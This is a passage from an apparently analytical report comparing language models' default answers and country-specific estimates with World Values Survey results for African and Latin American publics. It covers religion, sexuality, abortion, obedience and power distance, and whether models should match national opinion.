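The table compares these averages with a default answer of 10. The last two rows use Daryani and colleagues' scoring, in which the standard deviation is 3.21 and the homosexuality question makes up a fifth of the horizontal axis.

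| | Nigeria | Guatemala |
|---|---|---|
| Country's average | 2.01 | 3.73 |
| Gap from a default answer of 10 | 7.99 | 6.27 |
| Gap in standard deviations | 2.49 | 1.95 |
| Gap on the map's horizontal axis | 0.50 | 0.39 |

The average country is 0.40 units from the centre of that map. This one answer separates the model from Guatemala by about that distance, and from Nigeria by more.

The Nigerian average is old, but newer interviews strongly support the same conclusion. In the 2017–2022 round, 94% of Nigerians chose 1 to 3 and 2% chose 8 to 10. Even if everyone in each group had chosen the highest score in that group's range, the average would be 3.3, so the gap is at least 6.7 points.

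The share of people who agree with the model is easier to understand than either figure. In Guatemala, 7% of those who answered gave homosexuality a 10, and in Nigeria at most about 2% did. In Uruguay, about half chose 8 to 10, so the same default answer would be close to their view.

Changing the model's answer to match the Guatemalan average would not make it representative. The average is 3.73, and only 67 of the 1,205 people chose 4, the nearest whole number. A model meant to answer as a typical Guatemalan could give the most common answer, 1, or the median, 3. To describe Guatemalans as a whole, it should give the full distribution of answers.

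### Population estimates

When Daryani and colleagues asked four 2026 models to estimate how populations would answer, the estimates were much closer to the survey results than a default answer of 10.

| Question | Models' average | Pooled survey average | Difference | In standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homosexuality | 4.32 | 3.58 | +0.74 | +0.23 |
| Abortion | 4.14 | 3.23 | +0.91 | +0.32 |

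The models overstate acceptance of both. The error on abortion, relative to how much people's answers vary, is more than twice the error on the importance of God (0.14). The two columns may cover different mixes of countries, so these figures are rough.

Hedging could again explain part of this, since spreading some of an estimate evenly over the scale raises low averages such as these, just as it lowers the high one for God. A model would have to spread roughly a fifth of its estimate evenly to turn the survey's 7.67 on God into the models' 7.25. The same amount of hedging would raise the average for homosexuality from 3.58 to 3.95 and for abortion from 3.23 to 3.67, which is about half of each error. The other half could come from a liberal lean, from the mix of countries or from models hedging more on sensitive questions. The claim that models overestimate how liberal the public is therefore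 has some support, but the true lean is probably smaller than the table suggests.

For Guatemala and Nigeria, the overall averages can again separate how unusual each country is from how far off the models are. Guatemala's average of 3.73 is slightly above the pooled survey average of 3.58, but the difference is within sampling error. Guatemalans are among the less accepting Latin Americans but about as accepting as the average respondent worldwide. The models' overall average is 0.59 points higher than Guatemala's, entirely because the models give a higher figure for people in general. It is 2.31 points higher than Nigeria's, but 1.57 of those points arise because Nigerians are less accepting than the average respondent. As with religion, neither gap is the error of an actual estimate for the country.

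### Are the errors larger for these regions?

Mohammadi, Papadopoulou and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models*, tested about twenty models on moral norms in particular countries, comparing them with the WVS (19 behaviours in 55 countries) and Pew's 2013 survey (eight behaviours in 39 countries). For most models, they compared the probability the model assigned to a sentence such as "People in Nigeria believe divorce is ethical" with the probability of the same sentence with "unethical", and averaged the result over five pairs of words. OpenAI doesn't reveal the necessary probabilities for its chat models, so they asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini for a number from −1 to 1 instead.

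The better models agreed moderately with the surveys. GPT-4o's ratings had correlations of 0.50 with the WVS and 0.62 with Pew, and GPT-4o-mini's had 0.47 and 0.68. Some other models did worse than chance, including Llama 2 70B, with correlations of −0.33 and −0.60.

These correlations pool every combination of country and behaviour, so they are less informative about culture than they seem. A model can score fairly well by learning that people nearly everywhere condemn stealing and accept contraception, even if it can't distinguish Nigerian attitudes from Argentine ones. Correlating across countries for one behaviour at a time would be more useful for a study of African and Latin American publics.

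Mohammadi and colleagues also report the average error for each behaviour across all models. An error of 1 on their scale equals 4.5 points on the ten-point scale.

| Behaviour | Average error, scale of −1 to 1 | In points on a 1–10 scale |
|---|---|---|
| Homosexuality | 0.61 | 2.7 |
| Abortion | 0.60 | 2.7 |
| Divorce | 0.39 to 0.43 | 1.8 to 1.9 |
| A man beating his wife | 0.78 | 3.5 |
| Stealing property | 0.84 | 3.8 |

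The models make larger errors on homosexuality and abortion than on divorce, and even larger errors on stealing. Views on stealing vary much less between countries than views on homosexuality, so ignorance of other cultures can't be the main reason for the error on stealing. The averages include very weak models such as GPT-2, and the method rescales each model's scores to span −1 to 1, which could misplace behaviours that nearly everyone condemns. The errors are therefore a poor guide to how a 2026 model would perform.

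The survey averages may also make people look more disapproving than they are. Mohammadi and colleagues replaced missing answers with 0 before averaging, although the lowest real answer is 1. If those zeros were included, Guatemala's average would fall only slightly, from 3.73 to 3.66, but it would have fallen to 2.98 if a fifth of the sample had declined to answer. The effect would be largest where the most people avoid the question, which is often where the subject is most sensitive.

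The paper says models may match Western opinion but deviate markedly in places their training text covers poorly. It gives no average error for Africa or Latin America to support this, and its results by country are mixed. No model does well everywhere, and Falcon-40B does well in parts of the Middle East. The older study by Benkler and colleagues, described in the previous section, found its smallest errors for Nigeria and Venezuela.

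The answer depends on whether the researcher asks the model for its own view or asks it to describe a public's views. A liberal default answer on homosexuality is further from Nigerians than from most other publics because Nigerians are near the bottom of the scale. Whether models also make larger mistakes when they describe Nigerians or Guatemalans is an open question.

### Should models match these publics?

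Measuring a gap doesn't show that developers should close it. The case for closing it is strongest when people use the model to find out what a public thinks. A health charity planning a campaign in Nigeria needs to know that 86% of Nigerians call abortion unacceptable, and a group that protects gay Nigerians needs to know that 96% call homosexuality unacceptable. Neither would benefit from a model that made the public sound more tolerant than it is.

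Another argument is that models can change what people are trying to say. A Kenyan pastor who asks for help with a sermon against divorce wants the argument made well. If the model quietly softens it, the pastor ends up preaching someone else's view. Hundreds of millions of people now write with these systems, so small changes could add up. The companies making the systems are mostly in the United States and China, and Kenyans can reasonably ask who gave them the authority to shape what Kenyans say.

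This second argument is about individuals, though, so it supports helping the pastor because he holds the view, not because he is Kenyan. Seven in ten Kenyans don't call divorce unacceptable. A model that answered them as though they did would misrepresent their views, just as it would if it answered them as though they were Swedish.

One argument against matching a model's answers to national opinion concerns people outside the majority. Suppose a teenager in Lagos asks a chatbot whether something is wrong with him because he is attracted to other boys. A model matched to Nigerian opinion would answer yes, and he might have few people to ask instead. National majorities also change. If developers had matched a model to South African opinion in 2013, its answers would reflect a view that no longer has majority support.

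Majorities can also support unequal treatment. Even if most people in a country agreed that a husband should always know where his wife is, their agreement would be a poor reason for a model to advise a wife to report her movements. Someone who thinks models should match public opinion could answer that "equal rights" is itself a Western standard, so appealing to it reintroduces the original bias. Zhou and colleagues tried to meet this objection by using human rights documents from several regions.

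### The human rights study

Psychologists use "WEIRD" (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) to describe the narrow set of societies that supplies most of their research subjects. Zhou and colleagues asked whether models whose answers are less typical of those societies also give answers that conflict with human rights more often.

Researchers put World Values Survey questions to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama-3, Qwen and BLOOM, a multilingual model from 2022. The prompt named no country, so the models gave their default answers. For each model, the researchers ranked countries by how similar people's answers were to the model's. They then compared that ranking with five others, one for each WEIRD criterion (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic). Argentina and Chile don't count as Western in this scheme, although they score well on the other criteria.

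GPT-4, Qwen and BLOOM each received the text of a human rights document and judged whether each answer violated any of its articles. An answer counted as a violation if at least two of the three models classified it as one. The documents were the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and regional documents from Africa, the Arab world and South-East Asia. Two of the paper's authors also checked 150 answers by hand. They agreed with each other on 88%, and the models' verdicts matched the final human verdicts on 91%.

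In the table, a higher correlation means the model's answers are more like those of Western or democratic countries. The last two columns show the percentage of answers that violated at least one article.

| Model | Correlation with "Western" | Correlation with "democratic" | Universal Declaration | African Charter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 13.9% | 15.3% |
| GPT-4 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 11.9% | 13.1% |
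| Llama-3 | 0.23 | 0.38 | 14.7% | 16.2% |
| Qwen | 0.14 | 0.30 | 14.0% | 15.6% |
| BLOOM | 0.11 | 0.30 | 15.6% | 15.2% |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the less WEIRD models, BLOOM and Qwen, were 2% to 4% more likely to give answers that violate human rights, and that making models more culturally representative raises the risk of discriminatory answers.

The numbers only weakly support this. The 2% to 4% is the difference from GPT-4. Compared with GPT-3.5, the most Western model in the table, the rate of violations of the Universal Declaration is 0.1 percentage points higher for Qwen and 1.7 points higher for BLOOM. Under the African Charter, GPT-3.5 and BLOOM have nearly the same violation rate. Without GPT-4, the two remaining Western-leaning models average 15.8% and the two less Western ones 15.4%, so the relationship slightly reverses. Under the South-East Asian declaration, GPT-3.5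 has the highest violation rate of the five models, at 16.7%.

A simpler explanation is that GPT-4 was the most capable and most carefully trained of the five. BLOOM had no training as an assistant, and some of its bad answers have nothing to do with non-Western values. For example, both BLOOM and Qwen rated stealing property as somewhat justifiable, which is not a traditional African or Latin American view. To test the claim properly, researchers would have to train one model on the answers of a less WEIRD public and count its violations before and after.

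The scoring also confuses reporting a wrong with approving of it. One question asks how often opposition candidates in the country's elections are prevented from running. GPT-4 and BLOOM answered "fairly often", and the judges counted this as a violation of political rights. But a citizen who gives that answer may be complaining about the government. The human checkers disagreed mainly over gender equality and discrimination, and the models got about 85% of those disputed cases wrong. Accuracy is therefore likely to be lower than 91% on the subjects of this section.

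Even so, the study partly counters the charge of Western bias. The models' answers about women conflict with documents that African and Arab governments adopted themselves, and Zhou and colleagues find that most articles are similar across regions. The African Charter is better evidence than the Universal Declaration, which dates from 1948, when most of sub-Saharan Africa was still under colonial rule.

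The reply works better for gender equality than for the other subjects. Neither the Universal Declaration nor the African Charter mentions sexual orientation or abortion, so applying them to these subjects requires interpretations that many Nigerians would dispute. Regional treaties also differ on abortion. The American Convention on Human Rights, which Zhou and colleagues didn't use, protects life "in general, from the moment of conception". The Maputo Protocol, an African treaty on women's rights, requires its members to permit abortion after rape, among other cases. A developer therefore can't settle a model's default answer on abortion by telling it to respect human rights.

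Zhou and colleagues suggest Constitutional AI, in which developers train a model to follow a written list of principles, but they expect it to only partly resolve the conflict. They also propose a smaller test limited to survey questions with legal or ethical relevance, which would remove some of the odd cases.

### Describing a view and adopting it

Much of the dispute goes away once the model's task is clear. If a user asks what Nigerians think about homosexuality, the correct answer is that nearly all of them consider it unacceptable. Giving that answer violates nobody's rights, and a model can give it without agreeing. If the user asks whether homosexuality *is* wrong, the survey doesn't settle the question, because a belief isn't true just because 96% of a country holds it. Developers have to decide whether the model should take a position, set out the main views or decline to answer,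 and defend that choice on moral grounds.

Some prompts in this research do not clearly separate the two tasks. Mohammadi and colleagues used both "People in Nigeria believe divorce is ethical" and "In Nigeria, divorce is ethical". The second sentence could be a report of local opinion or a moral judgement. A low score on it might therefore reflect an accurate estimate of Nigerian opinion or the model's agreement with that opinion.

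Persona prompts fall between description and advice. A novelist who asks for a conservative Guatemalan grandfather wants him to sound like one, and the result is still a description. But if a company used people's locations to assign personas without telling them, the teenager in Lagos would get the majority's judgment as if it were the assistant's own advice.

Researchers can ask a model for both its estimate of public opinion and its own default answer to check whether it keeps the two separate. For Nigeria, a good estimate of the average answer on homosexuality would be near 2. The model's default answer should stay about the same whether the user writes from Lagos or Montevideo, unless the developer has deliberately chosen otherwise. If extra training on Nigerian survey data improves the estimate but also lowers the default answer, the model has learned to express the opinion as well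 as report it.

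## Measuring the gap on authority and obedience

When World Values Survey interviewers asked which qualities children should learn at home, 43% of Brazilians and 56% of Egyptians named obedience. *LLMs and Cultural Values* (Bulté and Rigouts Terryn, 2025) reports that ten language models from 2024 named it in only 5% of their answers for Brazil and 11% for Arab countries. Those models seem to greatly underestimate how much these publics value deference, but the gap was smaller for the four 2026 models that Daryani and colleagues tested. On average, these estimated that 31% of people would name obedience, against 38% in the pooled survey data. On a separate question, the same four models slightly overestimated how much people want more respect for authority.

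### What counts as deference

Authority and obedience cover several attitudes, and a person can hold one without the others. A mother in Nairobi, for example, may want obedient children and still think that citizens should question the president.

| Attitude | Question | Deferential answer | On the cultural map? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanting more respect for authority | Would greater respect for authority be a good thing? (E018) | Good thing | Yes |
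| Valuing obedience in children | Which qualities, up to five, are especially important for children to learn? (A042) | Obedience is among them | Yes |
| National pride | How proud are you of your nationality? (G006) | Very proud | Yes |
| Accepting unequal power | Four questions about bosses and organisations, in Hofstede's survey | High combined score | No |
| Respecting leaders rather than questioning them | Should citizens question leaders more, or show more respect for authority? (Afrobarometer) | More respect | No |

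The authority question (E018) is about whether more respect for authority would be good, so it doesn't measure how deferential people already are. Someone who thinks the young already respect their elders enough may answer "don't mind", and someone fed up with crime may answer "good thing" without being especially obedient. There are only three possible answers, so the pooled average of 1.55 and standard deviation of 0.731 are enough to work out the shares. About 59% of respondents said more respect would be good, 26% didn't mind and 14% said it would be bad, so wanting more respect is the majority view in the pooled sample and isn't peculiar to traditional countries.

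Respondents can choose only five of the eleven qualities, so a parent who values obedience may still leave it out. National pride is the weakest of the five measures because an opposition activist can be very proud of the country and have no respect for its government.

Afrobarometer's question is the most directly political. Respondents choose which of two statements is closer to their view, one for questioning leaders and one for respecting authority. The question would be useful for Ghana or Senegal, but answers about leaders can't substitute for answers about children.

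### How errors cancel on the axis

The vertical axis of the map averages eight items. The table compares the 2026 models' average estimate for each item with the pooled survey average. A plus sign in the last column means the error makes people look more secular than they are.

| Item | Models' average | Survey average | Error on the axis, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion, 1–10 | 4.14 | 3.23 | +0.32 |
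| Religious faith, share naming it | 31% | 41% | +0.20 |
| Importance of God, 1–10 | 7.25 | 7.67 | +0.14 |
| Obedience, share naming it | 31% | 38% | +0.14 |
| National pride, 1–4 | 1.53 | 1.55 | −0.03 |
| Determination, share naming it | 32% | 37% | −0.09 |
| Respect for authority, 1–3 | 1.48 | 1.55 | −0.10 |
| Independence, share naming it | 35% | 50% | −0.30 |

The four positive errors add up to 0.80 and the four negative ones to −0.52. Their sum is 0.28, and dividing by eight gives an error on the axis of only +0.035. Ignoring the signs, the average error is 0.16, nearly five times as large. If a study reported only the axis, the models would appear to describe people almost perfectly, although they are off by about a third of a standard deviation on both abortion and independence.

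The result can even reverse depending on which items a country's score includes. Egypt's vertical score, for example, leaves out God and abortion. If the models made exactly the table's errors when answering for Egypt, the errors on the six remaining items would average −0.03, and the models would appear to make Egypt slightly too traditional instead of slightly too secular.

Egypt's results on those six items are also the closest Daryani and colleagues come to testing deference in an African country. The models' estimates were on average 0.30 units from Egypt's surveyed position, one of the five largest gaps among the 40 countries. However, that distance also includes trust, happiness, petitions and national goals, so errors on authority or obedience may not be the main reason for the gap.

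As with religious faith, the models may fall short on obedience only because they name each of the four scored qualities too rarely. Obedience makes up 24.2% of the four shares combined in the models' estimates, slightly more than the 23.0% in the survey. Independence makes up 26.7% in the estimates, less than the 30.1% in the survey.

The error on the authority question is small and goes the other way, toward more deference than the survey found. It is equivalent to seven in every hundred people moving from "don't mind" to "good thing". Hedging can't explain it, because a model that spread its estimate evenly over the three answers would move toward an average of 2, which is less deferential than the survey. There is hardly any error on national pride.

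These results are pooled averages, which include few African answers. Errors for individual countries could cancel out within a single item, just as errors on different items cancel out on the axis. For example, the models might overstate deference in Germany and understate it in Nigeria and still get the average right.

### Obedience in Brazil and Egypt

Bulté and Rigouts Terryn give figures by country, though for older models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Their eleven countries include one in Latin America (Brazil) and one in Africa (Egypt). They asked the models to answer either as a human, in the country's main language, or as a person of the relevant culture, in that language or in English. Each model answered each question twelve times per type of prompt. Here are the shares that named each quality.

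| Quality | Brazilians | Models for Brazil | Egyptians | Models for Arab countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obedience | 43% | 5% | 56% | 11% |
| Religious faith | 37% | 2% | 82% | 31% |
| Independence | 27% | 83% | 14% | 43% |
| Determination | 23% | 82% | 11% | 67% |

The models' shares appear to pool all three types of prompt, so about a third of the answers for Brazil came from models answering in Portuguese as an unspecified human. Excluding those answers would not close the gap on obedience. Even if every answer that named obedience came from the other two types of prompt, the models would have named it in at most 7.5% of their answers as Brazilians.

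A fairer objection is that a model playing one person shouldn't reproduce national percentages, and might instead pick the five most popular qualities every time. This largely accounts for the gap on obedience in Egypt, where a typical person would leave it out because it ranks sixth, behind good manners, faith, tolerance, responsibility and hard work. In Brazil, however, obedience ranks fifth, so a model answering as a typical Brazilian should name it every time. Independence ranks eighth among Brazilians, yet the models named it in 83% of their answers. The gap is therefore clearer in Brazil than in Egypt, whether the models are meant to match national percentages or answer as one typical person.

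The order of the list probably had some effect, since obedience comes last and Bulté and Rigouts Terryn didn't shuffle the qualities. But unselfishness comes second to last, and the models named it in 58% of their answers for Brazil, nearly twice the share of Brazilians who did.

For Brazil, all four errors push the models toward the secular end. Together they would raise the vertical score by 0.48 units on Daryani and colleagues' scoring, which is more than the distance from the average country to the centre of the map. In the 2026 models' pooled estimates, the errors on the same four qualities shift the score by less than 0.01.

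The two sets of models err in opposite directions on independence. Across the eleven countries, the 2024 models named it in 71% of their answers, compared with 47% of people, while the 2026 models estimated that 35% of people would name it, compared with an actual 50%. The difference may reflect greater knowledge in the newer models, but the task also changed. Asking a model to choose five qualities for a child encourages it to give the same parenting advice it would give anyone, whereas asking it to estimate percentages does not. A researcher would have to give the same model both tasks to find out whether the model or the task matters more.

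### Power distance

The Dutch social psychologist Geert Hofstede used the term "power distance" for how far people accept that power is unequally distributed. The current version of Hofstede's questionnaire computes it from four questions, each with a five-point scale. *CulFiT* (2025), a paper on training models to handle cultural differences, gives the formula:

power distance = 35 × (Q7 − Q2) + 25 × (Q20 − Q23) + a constant

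Each Q is a country's average answer to that question. Question 2 asks how important it is to have a boss you can respect, and question 7 how important it is that your boss consults you. Question 20 asks how often people are afraid to contradict their boss, and question 23 whether organisations should avoid giving anyone two bosses. The score is high where people care more about respecting the boss than about being consulted, and where they are often afraid to disagree. The score concerns work, and people can be afraid to contradict a manager without thinking they ought to obey.

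Hofstede's published scores include a constant that outsiders can't recover, so a model's score can't be compared directly with a country's. Bulté and Rigouts Terryn checked whether the models put the countries in the right order. Averaged over the ten models, the correlation with the published scores was −0.04 when the prompts differed only in language and 0.62 when the prompt was in English and named the culture. With only eleven countries, a correlation has to be about 0.60 to be unlikely to arise by chance, so this result is encouraging but not strong.

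The study's figures allow a closer look at Brazil. Subtracting the eleven-country average from each score removes the constant. Before the constant is added, the formula gives scores from −240 to 240. The study rescaled that range to −1 to 1, so 0.01 on its scale equals 2.4 of Hofstede's points. The table uses results from the English prompts that named a culture.

| Country | Published score | Distance from the average, people | Distance from the average, models |
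|---|---|---|---|
| Arab countries | 80 | +17 | +7 |
| Brazil | 69 | +6 | −5 |
| Japan | 54 | −9 | +19 |
| United States | 40 | −23 | −12 |

Relative to the other countries, the models place both Brazil and the Arab countries about ten points too low. They put Brazil only seven points above the United States, compared with 29 in people's scores. This suggests the models underestimate deference in Brazil and the Arab countries, but the error is modest next to the one for Japan, which they rate as far too hierarchical.

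*The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025) is more positive. It finds that models' answers on power distance match the survey scores well, and that democratic countries consistently get lower values than non-democratic ones. The second finding raises the possibility that models may be guessing people's acceptance of hierarchy from their form of government. That would work well for Germany and China but badly for democracies with high published scores, such as Brazil (69) and India (77). The paper also reports that most of the variation on each of Hofstede's dimensions comes from one or two questions, so a good match on a dimension may be weak evidence of how well models answer the other two or three.

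The published scores are a doubtful standard because Hofstede's work began with employees of one international company, not national samples, and the dataset has a single combined score for Arab countries. *CulFiT* covers both Brazil and Argentina but measures success by one distance across all six of Hofstede's dimensions, so readers can't tell whether a model is wrong about power distance or another dimension.

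### Authority as a moral value

Psychologists also use the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. Its second version has 36 statements, and people rate how well each describes them from 1 to 5. Six of the statements concern authority, which *D3CODE* (2024), a study of how people across cultures judge offensive text, defines as "deference toward legitimate authorities and the defense of traditions". This definition combines two attitudes that the World Values Survey measures separately.

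*Cultural Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) compared people's answers to this questionnaire with those of two small models answering from different cultural perspectives. People's answers on authority differed strongly between cultures. Llama 3.1 8B showed little of this variation and gave answers near the middle for every culture. Mistral 7B showed more of it, but its answers were shifted away from people's for every culture.

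A model that flattens differences between countries, as Llama does, would understate support for authority among deferential publics even if it had no general lean against authority. Suppose people in one country average 4.2 on authority and people in another average 2.6, and a model gives 3.5 and 3.3. It understates authority by 0.7 in the first country and overstates it by 0.7 in the second, so its average error is zero. If the same happens with large models, the pooled averages above would not show it.

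Researchers can also use the questionnaire to see what models associate with deference. *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models* had a model answer it as each of 93,312 invented personas. Religiosity, national pride, values in raising children, views on gender equality, and tolerance of other groups best predicted a persona's authority score. These predictors are plausible, but the study didn't compare the authority scores with real people's, so it can't show whether the traits are more strongly related to authority scores in the model's answers than in people's.

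### How strong the case is

The evidence that models underestimate deference is weaker than the evidence for gaps on religion and sexuality. Nothing on authority compares with the default answers of 10 on homosexuality or Nigeria's near-maximum average on God. In the 2026 models' pooled estimates, the shortfall on obedience disappears once we allow for the models naming too few of the scored qualities. The same estimates lean towards overestimating deference on the authority question and are nearly exact on national pride.

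The best evidence for a gap comes from Brazil, where the 2024 models almost never chose obedience and underrated its power distance relative to other countries. Extending this finding to Africa would be a mistake, because Egypt's result is more ambiguous and Bulté and Rigouts Terryn's data include no country south of the Sahara.

Researchers could next have current models estimate how Ghanaians or Nigerians answer questions about obedient children and about questioning leaders, then compare each estimate with the matching survey. The authority and child-quality questions produced the most consistent answers in Nguyen and Ahmad's tests, so this should take fewer repeats than a study of abortion. The leaders question matters most, because a model that treats deference as a single trait would wrongly predict that people in a country where parents value obedience don't want to challenge the government.

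## Naming the country in the prompt

A user in Accra who thinks a chatbot answers like a Finn can tell it to answer like a Ghanaian. The extra line is free and requires no access to the model's training. In tests from 2024, naming the country cut the average distance between OpenAI's better models and the countries on the cultural map by more than a third. In 2026 tests of four newer models, it cut the distance by about two-thirds. The newer models may well contain more information about these countries, but the researchers also gave them a different task, which could explain much of the improvement.

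### The 2024 results

Tao and colleagues repeated their test of OpenAI's models with one change. For each of 107 countries, they told the model that it was an average human being "born in" and "living in" that country.

| Model | Average distance, no country named | Average distance, country named | Reduction | Countries that improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2.39 | 2.11 | 12% | 80% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 3.35 | 2.83 | 16% | 73% |
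| GPT-4 | 2.69 | 1.65 | 39% | 78% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 2.71 | 1.77 | 35% | 81% |
| GPT-4o | 2.42 | 1.57 | 35% | 71% |

The three later models gained much more than the two older ones. But GPT-4o, the newest, improved for a smaller share of countries than any of the others, and some very large changes in both directions don't show in its average.

| Country | GPT-4o, no country named | GPT-4o, country named |
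|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 4.10 | 0.36 |
| Taiwan | 2.40 | 3.94 |
| Luxembourg | 0.59 | 2.72 |
| Switzerland | 0.45 | 2.48 |
| Finland | 0.20 | 2.43 |
| Andorra | 0.21 | 2.26 |

With no country in the prompt, GPT-4o's position was already very close to Finland's. Naming Finland moved it at least 2.2 units, more than half the distance from its default position to Ghana's. Tao and colleagues take this to mean that the model struggles to represent some European countries. The scoring may also contribute, as explained below.

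Differences in starting distance explain some of the pattern. Finland started 0.20 units from GPT-4o's default, so naming the country could reduce the error by 0.20 at most but could increase it by much more. Ghana started 3.95 units away, so its error could hardly get much worse. African countries should therefore tend to gain more from country prompting than European ones, even if the model has no better information about them. Uruguay is a harder test because it started about 1.57 units away, which is also the average error after naming the country. Naming Uruguay helps only if the model describes Uruguayans better than it describes the average public.

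The article gives before-and-after distances for only the six countries above, none of them African or Latin American. The distances for Ghana, Nigeria, Zimbabwe, Brazil and Mexico are in its supplementary Dataset S6, which anyone citing the study on these regions should check first. Jordan is in the same cultural cluster as Ghana and started almost as far away, but Ghana may not have ended up as close.

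Tao and colleagues say they dropped Libya from GPT-3.5-turbo's results because the model refused to answer the homosexuality question under all ten descriptions. But they also report only two refusals on that question in 1,070 attempts, compared with 30 on abortion. These statements can't both be right, and perhaps Libya's refusals were on the abortion question.

### Forty countries and four newer models

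Daryani and colleagues published the most informative test so far of how well models place these publics when the prompt names a country. The test covers 40 countries, including four in Africa (Egypt, Morocco, Nigeria and Zimbabwe) and seven in Latin America (Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay). It leaves out Ghana, Kenya, Ethiopia and South Africa.

The model had to estimate the population's answers rather than answer as a persona. The prompt for Brazil began "Consider adults living in Brazil" and then gave the survey question almost word for word. For the qualities children should learn, the model gave a percentage for each quality. For national goals, it gave a probability for each of the twelve pairs of first and second choices. To show the format, the instructions included a sample answer about how often people eat breakfast, with a note to ignore its numbers.

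The researchers discarded refusals and badly formatted answers and asked again. This gave them a complete set of estimates, but it also hid any reluctance by a model to answer about homosexuality in Nigeria.

| Model | Average error, no country named | Average error, country named | Reduction | Average distance moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.53 | 0.15 | 71% | 0.55 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.49 | 0.18 | 64% | 0.39 |
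| GPT-5.5 | 0.55 | 0.19 | 65% | 0.49 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 0.62 | 0.24 | 61% | 0.45 |

Gemini's lead over Claude could be chance, but its lead over GPT-5.5 is too large for that. Qwen was clearly the least accurate of the four. Adding the year of the survey to the prompt made almost no difference to any of them.

The reductions look slightly better than they should because the starting point was poor. Still, the models' errors are 40% to 62% smaller than the average error of 0.40 that would come from giving the world average every time. This is a good result, and it means the models distinguish between countries rather than just giving less Western answers to everything.

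#### African and Latin American countries

The paper lists errors for the five countries with the lowest errors and the five with the highest. Brazil ranked second, after Iran, with an average error of 0.099 across the four models. Egypt ranked 36th, with 0.302.

| | Gemini | Claude | GPT-5.5 | Qwen | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 0.131 | 0.059 | 0.014 | 0.191 | 0.099 |
| Egypt | 0.119 | 0.303 | 0.307 | 0.479 | 0.302 |

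The other nine African and Latin American countries, including Nigeria, Zimbabwe, Morocco and Mexico, must lie between these extremes. The fifth-placed Philippines had an error of 0.109, so their average errors are between 0.11 and 0.30. The 30 countries in this middle group average about 0.18. Nigeria could be anywhere in the range, but the models must have placed it more accurately than Thailand (0.40), South Korea (0.35) or Japan (0.34). Four of the five worst errors were in East and Southeast Asia, so in these results the models did not do worst on Africa. The exact figures for all 40 countries are in a file that accompanies the paper.

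Egypt's average error is a poor guide to any one model. Gemini placed Egypt more accurately than it placed the average country, while Qwen's error for Egypt was four times as large as Gemini's. The measurement may also exaggerate Egypt's errors. Egypt's position leaves out the questions on God, abortion and homosexuality, so each remaining answer counts for more. Trust, for example, makes up a quarter of Egypt's horizontal score but a fifth of Brazil's. The missing questions can't be the whole explanation, because Iraq's position rests on even fewer answers and Iraq is not among the five worst-placed countries.

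When the prompt names Brazil, GPT-5.5's answers are 0.01 units from the Brazilian public's, roughly the error that survey sampling alone would produce. The model could still be wrong on individual questions, because errors on separate questions can cancel out. But its answers were not already this close before the prompt named Brazil. Brazil isn't among the five countries whose names moved GPT-5.5 least, so naming it must have moved the model by at least 0.13 units. The model therefore started about 0.12 or more units from Brazil.

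By contrast, the models describe Argentina and Uruguay much as they describe adults in general. Naming Uruguay changed Gemini's answers by only 0.05 units, so their accuracy can't have improved by more than that. The average improvement across all countries was 0.38. A user in Uruguay therefore gains almost nothing by naming the country, at least in this kind of task.

#### The errors that remain

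Averaging the signed errors shows whether a model errs in the same direction across countries. Positive numbers in this table mean the model places countries too far toward secular or self-expression values.

| Model | Traditional–secular axis | Survival–self-expression axis |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | −0.047 | 0.000 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | −0.049 | +0.043 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.046 | +0.085 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | +0.067 | +0.118 |

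When the prompt named the country, three models made countries slightly too traditional. This is the opposite of what their default answers would suggest, and it suggests that naming the country can make a model overshoot. The error is small, though. Gemini's is equivalent to overstating the importance of God by 1.15 points on the ten-point scale and getting the other seven parts of the axis right. Claude's is barely statistically significant, and is not significant when the prompt also names the year.

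The lean toward self-expression is larger in GPT-5.5 and Qwen. Qwen's is equivalent to rating the acceptance of homosexuality 1.9 points too high. But the published averages for each question, which cover all four models, suggest that the homosexuality question is not the main cause. Plus signs in these averages again mean too self-expressive.

| Question | Models' average | Pooled survey average | Error, in standard deviations |
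|---|---|---|---|
| Signing a petition, 1–3 | 1.94 | 2.20 | +0.32 |
| Homosexuality, 1–10 | 4.32 | 3.58 | +0.23 |
| Trust, 1–2 | 1.70 | 1.72 | +0.04 |
| National goals, 1–3 | 1.80 | 1.78 | +0.03 |
| Happiness, 1–4 | 2.01 | 1.89 | −0.17 |

The models' largest error is overestimating how willing people are to sign petitions. They also slightly underestimate how happy people report being. If that holds for Mexico, where reported happiness is very high, it would shift the models' placement of Mexico to the left and hide some of the error on petitions and homosexuality. As in earlier sections, the two averages may cover different mixes of countries, so they are only a rough guide.

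These average leans account for little of the total error. Gemini has no average lean on the horizontal axis and a small one on the vertical, yet it still misses the typical country by 0.15 units. Most of its error therefore differs from country to country, and shifting all its answers by the same amount would correct little of it.

The models' training data may also have included the World Values Survey's answers. The survey publishes its results country by country, and other websites repeat them. A model that has memorised Brazil's figures would do well in this test but might do badly on a question that nobody has asked Brazilians. The new survey round will allow a better test if researchers use models whose training ended before its results came out.

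### Why a persona and an estimate give different verdicts

A model that knew exactly how everyone in the World Values Survey answered would give the correct percentages if a researcher asked for them, as Daryani and colleagues did, and its position would match that of the people it described. If the researcher instead told it to answer as a typical respondent, it would reasonably give the most common answer to each question. The table shows how the most common answers score under Daryani and colleagues' method, which gives the surveyed population a score of zero for every part.

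| Part of the map | Survey average | Most common answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Traditional–secular axis** | | | |
| Importance of God | 7.67 | 10 | −0.76 |
| Abortion | 3.23 | 1 | −0.79 |
| Respect for authority | 1.55 | 1 (good thing) | −0.75 |
| National pride | 1.55 | 1 (very proud) | −0.75 |
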